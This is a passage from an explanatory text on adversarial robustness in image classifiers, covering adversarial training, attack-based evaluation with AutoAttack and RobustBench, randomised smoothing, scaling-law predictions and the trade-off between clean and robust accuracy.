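Only targeted attacks add features of another class, and Menn and colleagues show results of these attacks for closely related animals. A hen perturbed towards "cock" got a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" got orange fur and clearer stripes. Between distant classes, such as a car and a snake, the perturbation differs from network to network, and the features tend to cancel out when averaged. A bus and an ostrich are also distant classes, so the method gives no evidence that the 2013 perturbation concealed a neck and feathers.

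### Has the network missed the concept, or do people miss the pattern?

The ostrich error may mean that the network never learned what an ostrich is. The altered bus has no neck, legs or feathers, so a classifier that required such parts would have kept the label "bus". Goodfellow and colleagues compared these networks to a "Potemkin village", a convincing façade, because they work well on natural photographs but fail on other inputs.

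Dujmović and colleagues argue that networks make these mistakes because they give weight to the wrong things, so sharper eyes wouldn't lead people to make them too. The best reply is that people just can't see the patterns. But networks also fail when someone changes an object's colours or turns it to an unusual angle, and people see those changes and ignore them. Veerabadran and colleagues mention related evidence that networks become harder to fool when they are trained on more images or on several tasks at once, as one would expect if narrow training had left them with a poor representation of the object.

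The opposite reading, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner develops in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), is that the network has found real patterns that people can't perceive. Its strongest support is the relabelling experiment, in which networks learned from faint patterns to classify clean photographs. A pattern that predicts labels in new photographs carries information about the world, whether or not people can see it. Buckner compares this to the plumage of some birds, which looks dull to people but may look bright to birds with a fourth type of colour receptor. If so, the altered bus fools the network as a wax apple fools someone who can only look at it, by faking a cue that is usually reliable.

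Buckner connects this to an old puzzle about induction. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before some date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine explained that evolution had shaped people to find some similarities natural, because those had been useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this is a reason to trust human categories but not to dismiss all others. AlphaFold, a deep learning system, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 proteins at its first protein-folding contest. Buckner speculates that it may have done so by using the kind of patterns that make image classifiers vulnerable.

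He overstates the case by taking "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans. Formally, a feature is non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can reverse it, so a non-robust feature could still be visible. The 52% in the experiment with 2 grey levels suggests that people can see such patterns to some extent.

#### Real feature or artifact

Buckner doesn't fully accept either reading, because a pattern can be useful for prediction without being a property of the object. He calls such patterns artifacts. For example, the flare that a bright lamp leaves on a photograph reliably indicates where the lamp is, but its shape depends on the lens, and nobody in the room would have seen it. If networks produce something similar when they process photographs, a faint "ostrich" pattern could predict the label well without being a feature of real ostriches.

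Whether something counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. A film director may want lens flares in a scene, and a pattern that is adequate for sorting holiday photographs may be useless for studying birds.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell features from artifacts. Researchers could classify the faint patterns and trace each kind to the design choices that produce it. They could analyse the same data with very different methods and trust a pattern more if it keeps appearing. And they could test whether changing a pattern changes anything else, as it should if the pattern plays a causal role.

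Many perturbations transfer between networks, which seems to pass a version of the second test. But most of these networks learned from the same photographs by similar methods, so they could share an artifact. Buckner notes that we can't tell what to vary until we know which design choices cause which patterns.

His causal test is harder to apply to photographs, because editing a picture never changes the animal in front of the camera, whether the edit adds a painted neck or a faint texture. A researcher could learn more by photographing ostriches and emus with the same camera, in the same light and against the same background, and checking whether the faint pattern still separates them. If the pattern came from the savanna behind the ostriches, or from the cameras people take on safari, it should disappear.

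## What training against perturbations achieves

A network can learn to ignore faint patterns if its training images contain perturbations that reverse them. In adversarial training, a program computes perturbations against the network as it learns, adds them to the training images, and keeps the original labels, so a bus with an ostrich perturbation is still labeled a bus.

### One training step

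Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as a minimum over a maximum. With $r$ for the perturbation, it is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+r),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training images $x$ and their labels $y$. The inner maximum is the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum is the set of weights for which that damage is smallest. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between them:

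1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run an attack on each image, usually projected gradient descent.
3. Keep the perturbed images fixed and calculate how the loss for their original labels depends on the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, and start again with a new batch.

The attack has to run afresh in every round, because a perturbation computed for the old weights may not fool the new ones.

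The four-pixel classifier starts with weights (2, −1, −3, 1.5). A perturbation of 0.12 per pixel changes the bus image to (0.72, 0.28, 0.58, 0.42) and raises its margin from −0.85 to +0.05, so the classifier labels it "ostrich". One training step of size 0.5 on this perturbed image, with the label "bus", changes the weights to about (1.82, −1.07, −3.15, 1.39). The clean bus now has a margin of −1.13, and the worst perturbation of the same size raises it only to −0.23, so the label stays "bus".

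An ordinary step on the clean image would also have kept this bus correctly classified under attack, with a worst margin of −0.11. The two steps differ in their effect on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which determines how far an attacker can shift the margin. The ordinary step raises this sum from 7.50 to 7.53, and the adversarial step lowers it to 7.43. The perturbation has the same sign as the weight at every pixel, so subtracting a multiple of it moves each weight towards zero.

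### Robust to one step only

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean digits and copies perturbed with the fast gradient sign method. Its error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. As a control, they trained networks with random noise of the same size, and these had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on the perturbed digits. Random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so training on it teaches the network little.

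The 17.9% error rate was measured against a single attack. Digits perturbed to fool the original network, which had no adversarial training, gave the new network a slightly higher error rate of 19.6%. This is odd because an attacker who can read a network's weights should do at least as well as one who uses perturbations made for another network. The new network's gradient had apparently become a poor guide to which perturbations would fool it.

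One-step training can leave a network vulnerable to perturbations smaller than those it was trained on. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at a pixel's original value, rises to 3 when the pixel changes by 0.1, and falls back to 0.1 when the change reaches 0.25. A single step of 0.25 skips the peak and lands where the loss is low. Training on such steps lowers the loss only where they land, so a network can do well in training while the peak remains.

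*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a one-step training method called N-FGSM with slower ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With a budget of 8 grey levels, N-FGSM came close to the slower method, with robust accuracy of 22.7% against 23.8%. With 32 grey levels, it failed completely, with robust accuracy of 0.00% against 4.1% for ten-step training.

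In 2017, Madry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps and can stop at a peak that a single step would miss. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2 grey levels each, with the total change to any pixel value limited to 8. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training round with this setting takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training.

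### How researchers measure robust accuracy

An image counts as robustly classified if no perturbation within the budget makes the classifier mislabel it. Nobody can check this directly, because with a budget of 8 grey levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count is an upper bound on the number of robustly classified images, because a better attack may still find a perturbation that the others missed.

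The usual test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size automatically, one using the ordinary training loss and the other a loss based on differences between logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random squares of the image and uses only the network's outputs, so it works even if the gradient is useless. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public RobustBench ranking, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications.

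The ranking tests all networks with the same perturbation budgets, usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm. For some entries, the upper bound is loose. RobustBench reports that one network, built by adding a component to an existing robust network, scored 71.28% with AutoAttack but only 64.20% when evaluators also tried perturbations computed on the original network.

#### Defences that only hid the gradient

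A defence can stop gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples without removing any of them. If a program rounds the pixel values before classifying them, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. If the program resizes each image at random, the gradient changes from one run to the next.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently accepted defences in 2018 and found that seven relied on effects like these. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They handled steps such as rounding by calculating the gradient as if each step were a smooth function. They handled random changes by averaging the gradient over many random draws, as attackers do to make printed copies of adversarial images work.

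Attacks that use a smooth replacement for part of a network are still useful. In 2024, the MeanSparse method added an operation that suppresses small variations in the internal values of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. This raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack with a smooth replacement for the new operation lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the score without MeanSparse.

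### The best results so far

| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

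The network of Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The vision transformer comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack themselves. The April ranking doesn't include their network.

The ImageNet figure is the highest in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of RobustBench entries. It is a plain AutoAttack score for a network with MeanSparse, so a stronger attack might lower it, as one did on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report a higher figure, 71.0%, for a billion-parameter vision transformer that they trained on more than a billion captioned web images. The previous record was about 59.6%, and the largest earlier networks had about 200 million parameters.

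The best networks resist the known attacks on about three quarters of the small CIFAR-10 pictures, up from zero. Although the task has only ten classes, progress on the remaining quarter has been difficult.

### Would more scale close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million computer-generated pictures of varying quality, then fitted a formula to the results. For perfect training pictures it is

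$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that come out of the fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. The last term, $E$, stays however large they get.

The formula was useful in practice. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their training data. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters beat the leading network, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point.

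The formula implies that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The record network had used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond its data. It is also based on a single network family, the WideResNets.

#### How people did on the same pictures

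To find out what causes the ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team classified these images and got about 64% right on average. If people got the other 7,371 right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only three people, all on the research team, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so coarse that people misread some of them without any attack. The team's accuracy on the attacked pictures was 25% below its accuracy on the clean versions, which implies that the perturbation did not cause roughly a third of the errors.

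Still, the researchers classed 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid because hardly anyone could recognise the labelled object in them. Excluding these pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The researchers looked for invalid pictures only among the network's mistakes, so the correction could only raise its score. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the test needs to be fixed, since no classifier can be expected to recognise an object that a picture no longer shows.

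The record has improved little since then. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues is 1.3 points better. They needed a larger network and five times as many passes through the data to raise their first result from 71.31% to 74.97%. On ImageNet, where researchers had experimented less with scale, the jump from 59.6% to 71.0% suggests there was more to gain.

### A guarantee from random noise

Certified defences replace the upper bound with a proof that no perturbation within a given radius can change the answer. One of them, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

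Suppose that the classifier answers "bus" for a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. The smoothed answer is then "bus" for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability $p$. Moving the photograph by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. The share of "bus" answers then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$. With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the copies labelled "bus", the radius is 0.58.

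The first drawback is computing time, because the program has to estimate $p$ from many copies. The estimate is inexact, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Even if the classifier labels every one of 100,000 copies "bus", one can be 99.9% sure only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ.

The second drawback is lower accuracy, because the classifier has to recognise objects through the noise. If the ostrich perturbations had an ℓ2 length of about 2.5, a guarantee against them requires a σ of at least 0.66, or noise of about 170 grey levels. Ruling out a change of 1.7 grey levels therefore requires adding noise a hundred times as strong. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, a fifth of the length of the ostrich perturbations.

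Other methods prove robustness by calculating bounds on a network's outputs. RobustBench lists one such CIFAR-10 network, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the attacks missed adversarial perturbations for at most 0.4% of the test images. But the network's clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of an ordinary network.

### The loss of clean accuracy

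Adversarial training also costs accuracy on ordinary photographs. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones, and for 90 of them he could find the published accuracy of exactly the same design:

| Images and budget | Networks | Average change in clean accuracy, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 | −7.0 to −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 | −15.8 to −2.2 |
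| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −20.5 to +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 | −21.5 to −6.9 |

The figures for ordinary networks come from other people's training runs, so part of each difference may be due to the training recipe. Some robust networks also trained on extra images, which would make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

#### Is the loss unavoidable?

Bunzel credits Tsipras and colleagues with a theoretical analysis in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent. The same conflict appears in the bus and ostrich problem with the two numbers $u$ and $v$, where ignoring the faint number $v$ made the classifier more robust but less accurate. If photographs contain many patterns that are informative but fragile, as $v$ is, a network has to give up accuracy to become robust.

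Another explanation for the conflict is that robustness is poorly defined. Adversarial training requires the same label for every perturbation within the budget, even if the perturbed picture now shows something else, so the network is penalized for a reasonable answer. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce such pictures. A better definition could remove part of the conflict.

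A shortage of training data could also be responsible, since a network needs more examples to learn the right answer in a whole neighbourhood around each image. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and computer-generated CIFAR-10 pictures. With only real pictures, its accuracy was 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step attack. When 90% of the pictures were generated, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Both figures rose, which means that much of the first network's loss in accuracy was not due to an inherent conflict between the two.

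Even with plenty of data, there is still some conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Many researchers use a training loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 3, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.4%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.3%. Raising β further lowered both. In an ImageNet experiment by Wang and colleagues, using three attack steps instead of one in the last phase of training raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

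The three accounts can all be partly right. More data has removed much of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but no experiment has yet separated the share due to fragile patterns from the share due to the definition. Ilyas and colleagues filtered out the fragile patterns, and clean accuracy also fell. That fits the first account, though their filter may have removed other useful information.

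### Perturbations that resemble objects

The gradient for a photograph looks like static in an ordinary network, but in robust networks it often follows the visible shape of the object. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed in 2014 that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret.

The example with $u$ and $v$ offers a simple explanation. The more accurate classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the faint number $v$. A classifier that uses only $u$ has a gradient along $u$, the visible difference between the classes, so to fool it an attacker has to make the bus look more like an ostrich.

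This happened in some of the CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues studied. In about 280 of the 727 invalid pictures (39%), most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. Changes of at most 8 grey levels had made these pictures look like a different animal or vehicle. Gaziv and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose with larger perturbations.

But people could still see the labelled object in most of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong (1,902 of 2,629). The network can have also got at most 632 of these wrong without an attack, so at least 1,270 pictures in the test set of 10,000 were genuine adversarial examples.

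### What the budget leaves out

Robustness within one budget carries over only partly to other changes. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network against ℓ∞ perturbations and also tested it with ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (the ℓ1 norm sums the absolute changes). It beat earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points on ℓ2 attacks and 13 on ℓ1 attacks, so some of the benefit extends beyond the norm used in training.

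The defence quickly becomes less effective as the changes get larger. For a small CIFAR-10 network with ten-step training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* gives a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 8 grey levels, 22.3% at 16 and 11.5% at 32. The last figure is about the same as guessing among ten classes. People can still recognise most objects after a change of 32 grey levels.

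Rotating a photograph of a bus by a few degrees isn't a small change in any of these norms, even though a person sees the same bus, slightly tilted. The rotation moves every edge onto other pixels, and where a white pixel replaces a black one the change is 255 grey levels, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget. A sticker on the side of the bus isn't a small change in these norms either, because it completely changes the small area it covers. RobustBench started with norm budgets because researchers had studied them most, but an attacker has no reason to keep to them.
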